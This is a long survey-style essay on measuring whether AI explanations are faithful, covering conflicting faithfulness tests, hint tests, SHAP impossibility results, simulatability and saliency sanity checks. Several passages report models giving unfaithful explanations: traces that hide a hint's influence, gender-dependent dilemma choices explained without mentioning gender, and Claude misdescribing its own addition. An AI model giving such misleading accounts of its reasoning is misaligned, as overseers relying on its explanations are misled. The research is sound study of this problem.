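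Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that some common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of these tests apply to explanations that highlight words. Sufficiency measures how far the model's score falls when only the highlighted words remain, and a smaller fall is better. Comprehensiveness measures how far it falls when someone deletes those words, and a larger fall is better. Suppose a model gives the review "excellent, never boring" a positive score of 0.90:

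| Highlighted word | Score with only this word | Score without this word |
|---|---|---|
| excellent | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| never | 0.50 | 0.50 |

"Excellent" is the better explanation by sufficiency, because the score doesn't fall at all when only that word is kept. But "never" is better by comprehensiveness, because deleting it leaves "excellent, boring" and lowers the score by 0.40.

### Two tests of the same explanations

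*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of conflict for language models. Four models wrote post hoc explanations for 310 common-sense questions from the ECQA dataset, and two automated tests graded the explanations.

The LExT test averages three scores. For the first, the model writes questions based on its explanation and judges whether the explanation answers them. For the second, it rewrites the explanation to support a different answer, and the explanation scores a point if the new version changes the model's answer. For the third, it names the five most important words, and the explanation earns credit if the model detects that information is missing once those words are removed. Dhaini and colleagues set the pass mark at the 75th percentile of the scores for each model and dataset.

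In the other test, which I will call the edit test, the model edits its explanation as little as possible to make it support a different answer. In a new session, the model is given the edited explanation and answers the question again. The original explanation passes if the model now gives that different answer.

On average, the tests gave opposite results for 150 of the 310 explanations (48%). Of these, 104 passed only LExT and 46 passed only the edit test. Across all six of the study's datasets, the tests' results conflicted about half the time.

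Whether that is worse than chance depends on how often each test passes an explanation. Cohen's kappa makes the correction:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected if the two tests were unrelated. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Kappa also depends on how the agreements divide between joint passes and joint failures. For Llama 3.3 70B, the tests agreed on 142 explanations, or 45.8%. In the most favourable case, half of those were joint passes, which means LExT passed 202 explanations and the edit test passed 108. Unrelated tests with those pass rates would agree 45.4% of the time, so kappa is at most about 0.01. The maximum is also about 0.01 for Llama 3.1 8B and just below zero for GPT-4o-mini. Only for Mistral 7B, with a maximum of 0.29, could the tests agree even modestly beyond chance. For the other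 three models, the result of one test is almost no help in predicting the result of the other.

The pass mark may explain some of this disagreement. For Llama 3.3 70B, LExT passed at least 131 explanations, far more than a quarter, presumably because many had tied scores. Noise may also contribute, since both tests depend on text that the models generate anew each time. Running each test twice on the same explanations would show how much.

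The choice of test affected accuracy when Dhaini and colleagues used the highest-scoring explanations as worked examples in prompts for grade-school maths problems. Mistral 7B's accuracy was 5.7 percentage points lower with explanations chosen using LExT than with randomly chosen ones, and 40.5 points lower with explanations chosen using the edit test.

### One test, three graders

Researchers using the same faithfulness test can get different results depending on how they grade the answers. In a hint test, they add a cue to the prompt, such as an answer suggested by a professor, and check whether a model swayed by the cue acknowledges its influence. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, collected 10,276 cases in which 12 models had switched to the hinted answer, and graded their reasoning traces in three ways. A search for 38 patterns of wording passed 74.4%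 of the traces. Sending the rest to a panel of three language models raised the total to 82.6%. A separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4, passed 69.7%.

The gap was widest for hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with people. The search and panel together passed 97.3% of those traces, and Claude passed 53.9%. Only the search and panel passed the trace in 883 cases, and only Claude did in 2, which is too one-sided to be random error. A trace can mention the professor's suggestion and then argue for the answer on other grounds. The pattern search accepts any such mention, whereas Young intended Claude to pass a trace only if it treated the hint as a reason.

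The choice of grader also affected how the models ranked. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 under the search and panel but seventh under Claude. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.67, but a published faithfulness rate still means little without a description of the grader.

A faithfulness measure can also find a statistically significant difference between models and still rank them wrongly. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tested several measures on two models, using labels of what the models verbalised to decide which model was more faithful. One measure, based on how much the answer shifts without the reasoning trace, found a significant difference but rated the less faithful model as more faithful.

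### Consistency and faithfulness

The edit test has a more basic weakness. A model that always answered according to the paragraph it read would pass every time, even if its explanation had nothing to do with its original answer. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) make a similar argument about existing tests in general. These tests give a model specially designed inputs and check whether its outputs are consistent, but don't examine the computation that produced them. Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that the tests measure self-consistency, which they regard as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A network might use one internal process to answer and another to explain, and still produce matching text.

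They ran existing tests on 11 models and five tasks. On one task, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the share of Llama 2 7B's explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65% depending on the test. The range is this wide partly because some tests grade explanations given after the answer and others grade reasoning traces. Among the tests of reasoning traces alone, the share still ranged from 1% to 58%.

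On the same task, GPT-2, a much weaker model, scored 100% on a faithfulness test that plants a biasing suggestion and 0% on one that cuts the reasoning trace short. These scores can mislead because GPT-2 barely responds to edits of any kind. It ignored the suggestion, which counts as faithful, and the missing reasoning, which counts as unfaithful.

Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, uses SHAP to estimate how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two patterns. It needs no hand-picked edits to the input, and it accounts for how the model generates the explanation. But it relies on SHAP's definition of a contribution, and the same words could matter to an answer and an explanation for different reasons. Parcalabescu and Frank call CC-SHAP a measure of self-consistency too.

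Their argument is strongest against tests like the edit test and weaker against tests that plant a cause. If inserting a word changes the answer, the word influenced the answer, whatever happened inside the network, and an explanation that never mentions the word is incomplete. The omission may be forgivable because, as Parcalabescu and Frank point out, the new word may have shifted the model's focus to another part of the input, which the explanation could correctly cite. Failing such a test is still fair evidence that an explanation is incomplete, while passing it shows only that the explanation mentioned one influence.

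Later work has not solved the problem. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) still describes all existing measures for reasoning traces as proxies. *Position* (2026) treats several faithfulness tests as forms of self-consistency and proposes training models to do well on them. Such training would make it more important to know what the tests measure.

### The assumptions behind perturbation tests

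Many of these tests alter an input and look for a change in the output, just as LIME does. Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions behind tests of faithfulness, and Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that all three fail for language models:

- The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. But the variation between runs and between retrained models, described in the previous section, undermines this.
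- The prediction assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. But even a change in spacing or capital letters can alter a language model's answer.
- The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others, and that each part contributes independently. But a language model may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training. Some models go on predicting a text's sentiment after researchers have removed every word that expresses it.

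Perturbed text can also be so unnatural that a model refuses to answer. LIME and SHAP have a similar problem with out-of-distribution inputs.

Some of these objections are weaker than others. Researchers can allow for random variation by repeating each test, and for sensitivity to wording by measuring how often harmless rewordings change the answer. The sentiment example may even count in favour of perturbation tests. As Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge, if an explanation attributes a prediction to certain words and removing them doesn't change it, the explanation may well be wrong. But it could still be right. In the review example, deleting "excellent" barely changed the score because "never boring" was enough to keep it high.

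The assumptions did not hold for older models either, but language models make the problem worse. In the loan table used to explain SHAP, the effect of debt depends on income, so the two features do not contribute independently.

Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to pay more attention to whether explanations help people act sensibly. They also think nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so their proposal still needs some test of faithfulness.

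### Choosing a test by its use

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the general idea of faithfulness leaves three choices open: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what result counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Two tests that differ on these choices can disagree and both be legitimate, and the purpose of the explanation can help decide between them.

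In the loan table, for example, an applicant with a low income and high debt scores 0.10, against an average of 0.40. SHAP attributes −0.25 of the difference to income and −0.05 to debt, so debt is a small part of why she scored below average. But debt should not be on a list of single changes that would help her, because paying it off would leave her score at 0.10, while a high income would raise it to 0.50. These answer different questions, so there is no need to choose one as the true explanation.

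When American lenders turn down an applicant, they must send a notice stating the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues apply their approach to a bank's proposed procedure for these notices, which uses a form of SHAP to choose the reasons. The legal setting justified some of the procedure's choices but left others open, even though this use has written rules and a fixed list of features.

The same approach explains Young's results. A monitor that looks for suspicious cues may need only a mention of the hint, so the pattern search could be enough. But an auditor who wants to know why the model chose its answer needs Claude's stricter standard.

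But stating a use does not make an unreliable test reliable, and the near-zero kappas for the ECQA explanations may partly reflect unreliability. It also lets companies choose a use that makes their explanations look good. And some uses are hard to state precisely. For example, an overseer who reads rationales to catch unexpected misbehaviour cannot list in advance all the comparisons that matter.

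*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) grades explanations by how much they help predict what a model will do on new inputs, a criterion that is easier to specify.

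## Whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour on other inputs

Someone who has been refused a loan usually wants to know what would change the answer. An explanation helps her if it lets her predict how the model would treat a different application, and anyone can check that prediction by running the model. But Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for models about as flexible as an ordinary neural network, someone who uses SHAP values to predict the effect of changing a feature may do no better than guessing.

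### Two models with the same SHAP value

The proof covers every feature attribution method that has two properties:

- A method is complete if it has what Lundberg and Lee called local accuracy, so that an input's attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output.
- A method is linear if it treats features separately whenever the model does. When the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's attribution must be the one it would get if its own function were the whole model.

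SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. LIME and the plain gradient don't, so the theorem says nothing about them.

An example with one feature shows the idea. Suppose a lender's model considers only the size of the loan, scaled from 0 to 1, and past requests fall evenly across that range. An applicant has asked for 0.5 and wonders whether to ask for slightly more or slightly less. Here are two models the lender might be using, with straight lines between the points:

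| Loan size | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A's score | 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Model B's score | 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 |

Each graph is a triangle with a base of 1 and a height of 0.6, so both models have an average score of 0.30. Each model has only one feature, so completeness requires that feature's attribution to be 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 in both. But the applicant should ask for more under Model A and less under Model B, and she can't tell which to do from an attribution of 0.20.

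The reverse can also happen. Suppose Model C matches Model A between 0.4 and 0.6 but rises in a straight line to a score of 1 at each end of the range. Its average score is 0.70, so the attribution is −0.20. Models A and C give identical scores to every loan near hers, yet SHAP gives them attributions with opposite signs because they differ on loans she never considered.

Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this construction. For any behaviour near the input and any attribution, one can extend the model with straight lines outside that neighbourhood and choose their slopes so that the average output gives that attribution. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because one can build the model as a sum and adjust each part separately.

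Now suppose the applicant has a rule for reading SHAP values, and on seeing 0.20 it tells her to ask for more with probability p. She is right with probability p under Model A and 1 − p under Model B. The two add up to 1, as they would if she ignored the explanation and tossed a coin. The theorem states this as

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where specificity is her lowest chance of being right over all models of one kind (such as those that favour larger loans), and sensitivity is her lowest chance over all models of the other kind.

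The theorem applies only if the model class is rich enough to include these bent lines and some of the data used for the average lies outside the neighbourhood. It does not apply to linear models, or to the plain gradient if the question concerns a small enough change. The gradient is +1 for Model A and −1 for Model B, which is what the applicant needs to know.

Han and colleagues prove that a linear explanation must fail in some neighbourhood. Bilodeau and colleagues' result is more troubling for SHAP because it shows that the failure can occur right around the applicant's input.

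### Real networks, and a remedy

A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often trained models resemble A and B, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. They tested whether explanation methods could be used to predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature, for changes of up to 10% of the feature's range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. LIME, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to chance on images.

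These questions favour methods that use only points near the input. SHAP compares an applicant with the whole population, and 0.20 correctly measures how far her loan size puts her above the average. But people use SHAP values to answer other questions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on overall survival. The theorem shows that this inference isn't safe.

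Their remedy is to state the question precisely and then put it to the model by running it on changed inputs. Suppose someone wants to know whether a feature affects the output at all. She tries n random values within a distance δ of the original and watches for any change. If some value in that range would change the output by at least ε, and the output never changes more than L times as fast as the feature, her chance of noticing is

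1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five tries succeed with probability 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%, and she never raises a false alarm. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that might act together. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 runs.

The theorem concerns methods that must give each feature one number and make the numbers add up to a fixed total, so it doesn't apply to rationales. A language model in the lender's place could write that it would score a slightly larger loan higher. But it could write that even if it would score the loan lower, so a rationale isn't informative just because the theorem doesn't apply to it. The remedy still works for rationales, since one can ask a reader to predict the model's next answer from its rationale and then run the model to check the prediction.

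### Simulatability

Researchers use the term simulatability for how well an observer who has a model's explanation can predict the model's answers to other inputs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports the largest test of simulatability on recent language models. Its researchers asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon quit, and each model answered and explained its answer. The researchers then paired each question with a counterfactual input, which differs from the original in a few known respects.

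Most of these inputs were real records from the same dataset that differed from the original in one or two features. Real records avoid the implausible cases that artificial edits can produce, such as an executive on an entry-level salary. The 7,000 pairs came from seven datasets.

Five language models served as predictors. Each saw the original question, the first model's answer and the new question, and guessed how that model would answer the new question. It guessed once without the explanation and once with it. If A₀ is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and A₁ their accuracy with it, the normalized simulatability gain is

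NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 0.30, so the explanations removed a net 30% of the errors. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the explanations made no difference, and a negative value means predictors did better without them.

All 18 models had positive gains, from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. The table shows five of them, along with the share of pairs on which all five predictors were wrong despite having the explanation:

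| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All five predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

A model can have a lower gain because its answers are easier to predict without an explanation. This is why Claude Opus 4.5 has a lower gain than Gemma 3 27B, even though the predictors were slightly more accurate about Claude when they had explanations.

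### What produces the gain

Some of the gain comes from correcting the predictors' bias towards expecting a changed answer. When the first model kept the same answer, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 38.8% of the time without the explanation and 20.4% of the time with it. The other four predictors had the same tendency to a lesser degree. An explanation could help just by making the original answer seem less likely to change, without revealing how the model reached it. The next section describes how swapping in another model's explanation of the same answer helps to separate these effects.

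Explanations also helped stronger predictors less. They raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 65.0% to 76.9%, a normalized gain of 34%. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose from 79.4% to 84.2%, a normalized gain of 23%, although it made predictions on fewer pairs. A capable observer can apparently work out for itself much of the information in an explanation. Explanations may therefore become less useful to automated monitors as the monitors improve, even if the explanations get no worse.

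Larger Qwen 3 models explained themselves better, with gains rising steadily from 11.0% to 35.6%, but the commercial models showed no clear trend with size. More reasoning time made no measurable difference for GPT-5.2 and helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 only slightly. For the Qwen 3 models, the explanations written for users were more useful to predictors than the raw reasoning traces. The traces were over five times as long, so the useful parts may have been harder to find.

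The first section raised the worry that rewarding models for responses people like might make their explanations convincing at the expense of faithfulness. Results from Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish intermediate versions, offer some evidence against this. The researchers measured the gain at successive stages of the model's training. It was flat or falling while the model learned from general text, then mostly rose during the later training that turns it into an assistant, which includes learning from preferences between responses. However, this is only one family of models, and general competence may have improved too.

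On these tasks, a model's stated confidence was a better guide to how much its explanation helped predictors than to whether its answer was correct. When Claude Opus 4.5 reported high confidence, its explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 16.8 percentage points, compared with 8.9 at medium confidence and 2.9 at low. Explanations from the other commercial models also helped more at high confidence than at medium. Yet across all 18 models, answers given with high confidence were correct no more often than the rest.

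### Explanations that mislead every predictor

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* calls an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors get the model's new answer wrong after reading it. The rate was between about 6% and 9% for the commercial models tested, and reached 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model. The definition doesn't require that the predictors would have been right without the explanation, so some of these explanations may only have failed to correct a mistake.

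These shared failures make up a large part of all errors. For GPT-5.2, the average predictor was wrong on about 18% of pairs when given the explanation, and all five predictors were wrong on 7.7% of pairs. If their errors had been independent, all five would have been wrong on about one pair in 5,000. Adding more predictors of the same kind would therefore do little to catch these cases.

One example involves a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. It can continue into a concrete barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that staying on course is generally better than swerving into people. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same two choices and also appealed to a principle against taking harmful action. Both models spared the women each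 time, and neither mentioned gender in its explanation.

Each model answered each version only once, so the answers may have changed by chance, especially in a dilemma with equal numbers of deaths on both sides. Chance is less likely because two models changed in the same direction. Repeating both versions many times would show whether the change was due to chance.

If a model answers the same question differently from one run to the next, no predictor can always be right, whatever the explanation. To find the limit, the researchers ran two models repeatedly and calculated the gain for an ideal predictor that always chooses the model's most common answer. That gain was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The measured gains were 35.6% and 34.9%, so the explanations achieved less than half of what was possible. Randomness explains only a small part of the shortfall, though no short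 account of one decision could cover every neighbouring case.

### Asking a model what would change its answer

A reader can ask the model directly for a counterfactual instead of predicting its behaviour from an explanation. The refused applicant wanted this kind of answer. A doctor might likewise ask what would have to be different for the model to rate a patient as low-risk, and the model might reply that a systolic blood pressure of 110 would be enough.

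Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested whether such answers are true. They built three small datasets containing every combination of values for two to four features, such as age and education for predicting income. They ran seven language models on every combination, so they knew exactly where each model's answers changed. They then asked each model to alter an input so that it would give the other answer, and tested the altered input in a new conversation to see whether it did.

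When the request didn't limit the size of the edit, the edits nearly always changed the model's answer but were much larger than necessary. Edits by OpenAI's o3 changed its answer every time, but on house prices they went further than necessary by an average of 42% of the data's full range. When asked what would make it value a house above $1.5 million, o3 proposed the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. A user learns little from being told that a house with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet would be expensive.

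When the researchers asked for the smallest edit that would work, the models usually changed too little. On the income data, the share of edits that changed the answer fell from 97% to 36%. A person who made the suggested change would often get the same result. Even with this instruction, the models found the smallest working edit only 14.9% of the time on average.

Mayne and colleagues investigated why the edits failed. They reworded the income question 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91.4% of its failed edits failed under every wording, so randomness was not the main cause. The arithmetic of comparing edits was not the main cause either, since the reasoning models could pick the closest of four options at least 98% of the time. The models seemed not to try to predict their own answers. In 30 reasoning traces that the researchers read, DeepSeek-R1 70B discussed the decision as though another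 model would make it. Telling it explicitly to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

Researchers have suggested that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation. The older explainability tools have an advantage here because they run the model on changed inputs, whereas a language model writing a single reply has to guess what it would do. A simple search program could have found every correct edit in the datasets studied.

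The results for text are more favourable. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models to make small edits that would reverse their own judgments. The models labelled film reviews as positive or negative and decided whether one sentence follows from another. The success rate ranged from 3%, for the smallest Llama model on film reviews, to about 96%, and each doubling of model size added about 12 percentage points. The edits generally stayed close to the original text, so the overshooting in the earlier study did not recur, although nobody can check every possible sentence to rule out a smaller edit that would have worked.

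Success on film reviews is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it may seem, because replacing "dull" with "engaging" would change almost any reader's judgment. A model can do that without knowing anything particular about itself, but to find the age at which it starts to predict a high income, it must know its own threshold. That difference may also explain why rationales can help predictors even though self-written counterfactuals so often fail. The simulatability tests grouped ages and incomes into broad bands, so knowing which features counted and in which direction often helped, even without knowing exactly how much they counted.

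Kalyvas and colleagues also had the models list the important words first and then edit only those. This usually produced smaller edits that better matched the words human annotators had marked. They conclude that the list made the explanations less faithful, but their figures show a mixed effect. Edits reversed the judgment 63% of the time with the list and 62% without it, averaged over all 20 combinations of model and task. The clearest drops, of about 10 percentage points, were for the two largest Qwen models on film reviews, where the edits revealed less about the model even though they looked more reasonable to a person.

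### When people make the predictions

The predictors in the large study were language models, and people may not benefit as much. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested both kinds of predictor. Models first answered yes-or-no questions that need some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Two language models acting as judges and 28 human volunteers then predicted how the models being tested would answer altered versions of the questions. The volunteers saw explanations from GPT-4 only.

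Explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy by about 0.30 and the stronger judge's by about 0.15. Explanations the model wrote before its answer helped about as much as those it wrote afterwards. The gains are large partly because accuracy without explanations was low. On one set of questions, the weaker judge's was 0.405, worse than tossing a coin. The judges first had to decide whether they could infer an answer at all, so the explanations may have made them more willing to guess as well as more accurate when they did.

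The volunteers' accuracy rose only from 0.614 to 0.634, a normalized gain of about 5%. That is about 14 extra correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. But their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some volunteers abandoned correct predictions after reading a persuasive but irrelevant detail. One read a comparison of mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

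This study was small and used an older model, so it doesn't show that people gain nothing from current rationales. But it suggests that language models are poor substitutes for people, because the judge agreed with the volunteers' yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time.

Hong and Roth also found that the result depends on how one alters the questions. They altered some by adding a relevant fact and others by changing a word such as "all" to "some", and had language models write the rest. People's predictions improved most, by six percentage points, on the questions with an added fact, and barely improved on those written by language models. Each type had only 100 predictions, so the exact order means little, but a simulatability score still needs a description of the questions used.

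### Why an average gain is not an assurance

Suppose again that accuracy rises from 70 correct predictions in 100 to 79. The explanations may have corrected nine errors and caused none, or corrected 19 and caused ten. The normalized gain is 0.30 in both cases, but in the second, ten predictions that would have been right without the explanations are now wrong. This difference would matter a great deal to an overseer who relies on each explanation individually.

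An average over many subjects can also hide a subject on which explanations make predictions worse. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the gain was 42.8% for questions about diabetes and 6.0% for moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, the two smallest Qwen 3 models and every Gemma 3 model had negative gains. Gemma 3 12B had a gain of −30.4% on the dilemmas, although its overall gain was 33.7%. A hospital that chose this model for its overall gain and then used it for questions of medical ethics might predict its behaviour better without reading its explanations.

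Random samples can also miss rare failures. If one explanation in 10,000 were badly misleading, a sample of 7,000 would miss the problem about half the time. The failures might not be random either. The test questions gave the models no obvious reason to hide anything, and a model that did have a reason might explain itself accurately except in the cases that mattered. In their summary, Mayne, Kang and colleagues describe the datasets as only tangentially related to AI safety and call for tests on questions about alignment.

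These results also don't show that rationales work better than SHAP. The theorem shows that SHAP has no worst-case guarantee, but neither do rationales. Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments did measure typical performance, but on small networks and with different questions. A fair comparison would give the same predictors SHAP values for some of a language model's decisions and the model's own rationales for others, then count how many errors each type of explanation removed.

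## Whether an explanation is specific to the model that gave it

A financial adviser who had never seen a bank's model could still explain why it turned an applicant down. The adviser might point to low income and high debt, which make lenders cautious, and would often be right. But this explanation would be about lending in general, so it would stay the same if the bank replaced its model. Researchers can test whether an explanation is specific to one model by changing the model and seeing whether the explanation changes too.

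### Saliency maps of untrained networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, applied this idea to saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influence an image classifier. A network stores everything it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The researchers replaced the weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and redrew the map at each stage. By the end the network had lost everything it had learned, so a map that depended on that learning should have changed completely.

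They also trained networks on images whose labels had been shuffled. Such a network can only memorise its training images, so it does no better than guessing on new ones. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses gave the same explanations as one trained on the real diagnoses, those explanations could not have been about how scans relate to diagnoses.

The plain gradient passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients from one of the network's last layers to draw a coarse heat map. Guided Backpropagation produces cleaner pictures by discarding negative values as it works backwards through the network. It failed, and its maps hardly changed however many layers the researchers randomised. A combination of the two methods failed in the same way.

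Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input gave mixed results. In their maps of a photograph of a junco, a small songbird, the bird's shape remained visible after the researchers had randomised several parts of the network. But the signs of the attributions, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, became unrelated to the original signs almost immediately. Someone who looked only at which pixels were bright could easily have missed this change.

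The shape survives because Gradient × Input multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value. In an image of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so their attributions are too, whatever the network does. Even random gradients therefore produce a map in the shape of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues compared the methods that failed with an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a network, and found the pictures strikingly similar. An outline of a bird seems a convincing explanation for the answer "bird", even when it depends only on the photograph.

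An unchanged map doesn't always mean the method is at fault, though. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a digit is the only object in its image. A correct map for a trained network should highlight the digit, but a map for an untrained network may highlight it too, because there is nothing else to highlight. So they built tasks where the two maps should differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the untrained one, so Guided Backpropagation passed.

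Yona and Greenfeld still accept that a useful explanation must depend on the model. Their result does not help someone who uses Guided Backpropagation on ordinary photographs, where the method's maps may look the same whether or not the network has learned anything. Their result does show that comparing two models' explanations is a fair test only if the correct explanations would differ.

### Why a rationale might be generic

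Language models learn from human text, which is full of explanations of why patients fall ill and why employees quit. A model could therefore write a sensible rationale from the question and answer alone, much as an edge detector outlines a bird using only the photograph. If models do this, one model's explanation of an answer should be about as informative as another's.

Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that a model's account of its own answer isn't a real explanation of it. When a user asks for an explanation, the response is "simply another execution of the language model", which predicts one word after another as it did before. A real explanation would have to draw on the weights, activations or training data that produced the answer, and the model can't report these if it has no access to them while it writes. Sarkar calls these texts "exoplanations"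 because they come from outside the process they seem to describe. He suggests that chatbots tell users they can't explain their own behaviour, then offer arguments for and against the answer to help users judge it.

Sarkar contrasts these texts with LIME, SHAP and saliency maps, which he considers grounded in the model's workings. The sanity checks show that even a method grounded in this way can reveal little about the particular model. Guided Backpropagation calculates its maps from the network's weights, yet the maps can be almost the same whatever the weights are.

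The argument also depends on the claim that the model has no access to its earlier computation. Much of that computation is still available when a model explains itself in the same conversation (see the first section). Even in a new conversation, the same weights produce both the answer and the explanation. A network that strongly associates short tenure with quitting may predict that a new employee will quit and also give short tenure as the reason, without examining itself. Sarkar's argument is a good reason to doubt that rationales are specific to the model, but ruling out that they are would take an experiment.

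### How Claude added 36 and 59

One well-known example supports Sarkar. Researchers at Anthropic, writing in the online journal Transformer Circuits Thread, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They broke the network's activity into features, each of which responds to a recognisable kind of input, and followed how the features influenced one another. The model used two routes at once. One added something near 36 to something near 60 and estimated a total near 92. The other used a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95.

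When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, saying it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The researchers traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same two routes. They suggest that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add as training gradually adjusted its weights until its answers were right.

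*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classes this example as "lossy, not false", meaning that the explanation leaves out a shortcut but doesn't misdescribe the rest. That seems generous, because although Claude's account of the last digit matches what the researchers found, they found nothing that corresponds to carrying the 1. Their method captures only part of the network's activity, so it could have missed some form of carrying.

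The explanation would also do well on a test of simulatability. Someone who believed that Claude carries the 1 would correctly predict its answers to most other sums, because that method and the one Claude actually uses both give the right total. An explanation can therefore help people predict a model's behaviour without describing anything specific to that model.

### Swapping explanations between models

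Randomising a language model's weights would not make a good test, because the model would no longer write sentences. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* instead repeated the prediction experiment described in the previous section, but replaced each model's explanation with one from a different family of models. Each replacement explained the same answer to the same question.

The table gives the average normalized simulatability gain for the three leading models in each family. This gain is the net share of predictors' errors that the explanations removed. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how much of the gain remained after the swap.

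| Model family | Gain with own explanation | Gain with another family's explanation | Share of gain remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

In every family, a model's own explanations did better than other models' explanations, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. These differences are small but unlikely to be due to chance. Of every 100 mistakes that predictors made about the GPT-5 models, the models' own explanations removed about 36, compared with about 32 for other models' explanations.

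In a separate comparison, the researchers swapped explanations only between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, each set to several levels of reasoning effort. The advantage of a model's own explanations was larger here, at 3.4 to 8.9 points, and 72% to 90% of the gain remained after the swap.

In one case from this comparison, both models predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized the employee's short time at the company, while Claude's cited low pay, a junior position, age and education. The researchers then asked both models about a similar employee with more education and more time at the company, and the models gave different answers. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's answer when they had that model's explanation, and were wrong when they had the other model's.

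Some of the gain could come from correcting the predictors' habit of expecting too many changed answers. A swapped explanation defends the same answer, so it should correct this habit equally well. The correction therefore can't easily account for the extra points that a model gets from its own explanations, but it could account for some of the gain that remains after the swap.

### Generic reasons or shared reasons

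There are two ways to interpret the 88% to 95% that remained. Rationales may be mostly generic, so that the question and answer determine most of what a model writes. Or the models may decide in similar ways, since they learned from much the same text, and any competent model that looks for heart disease will probably pay attention to chest pain. An accurate explanation of one model would then be fairly accurate for another, and swapping their explanations should make little difference.

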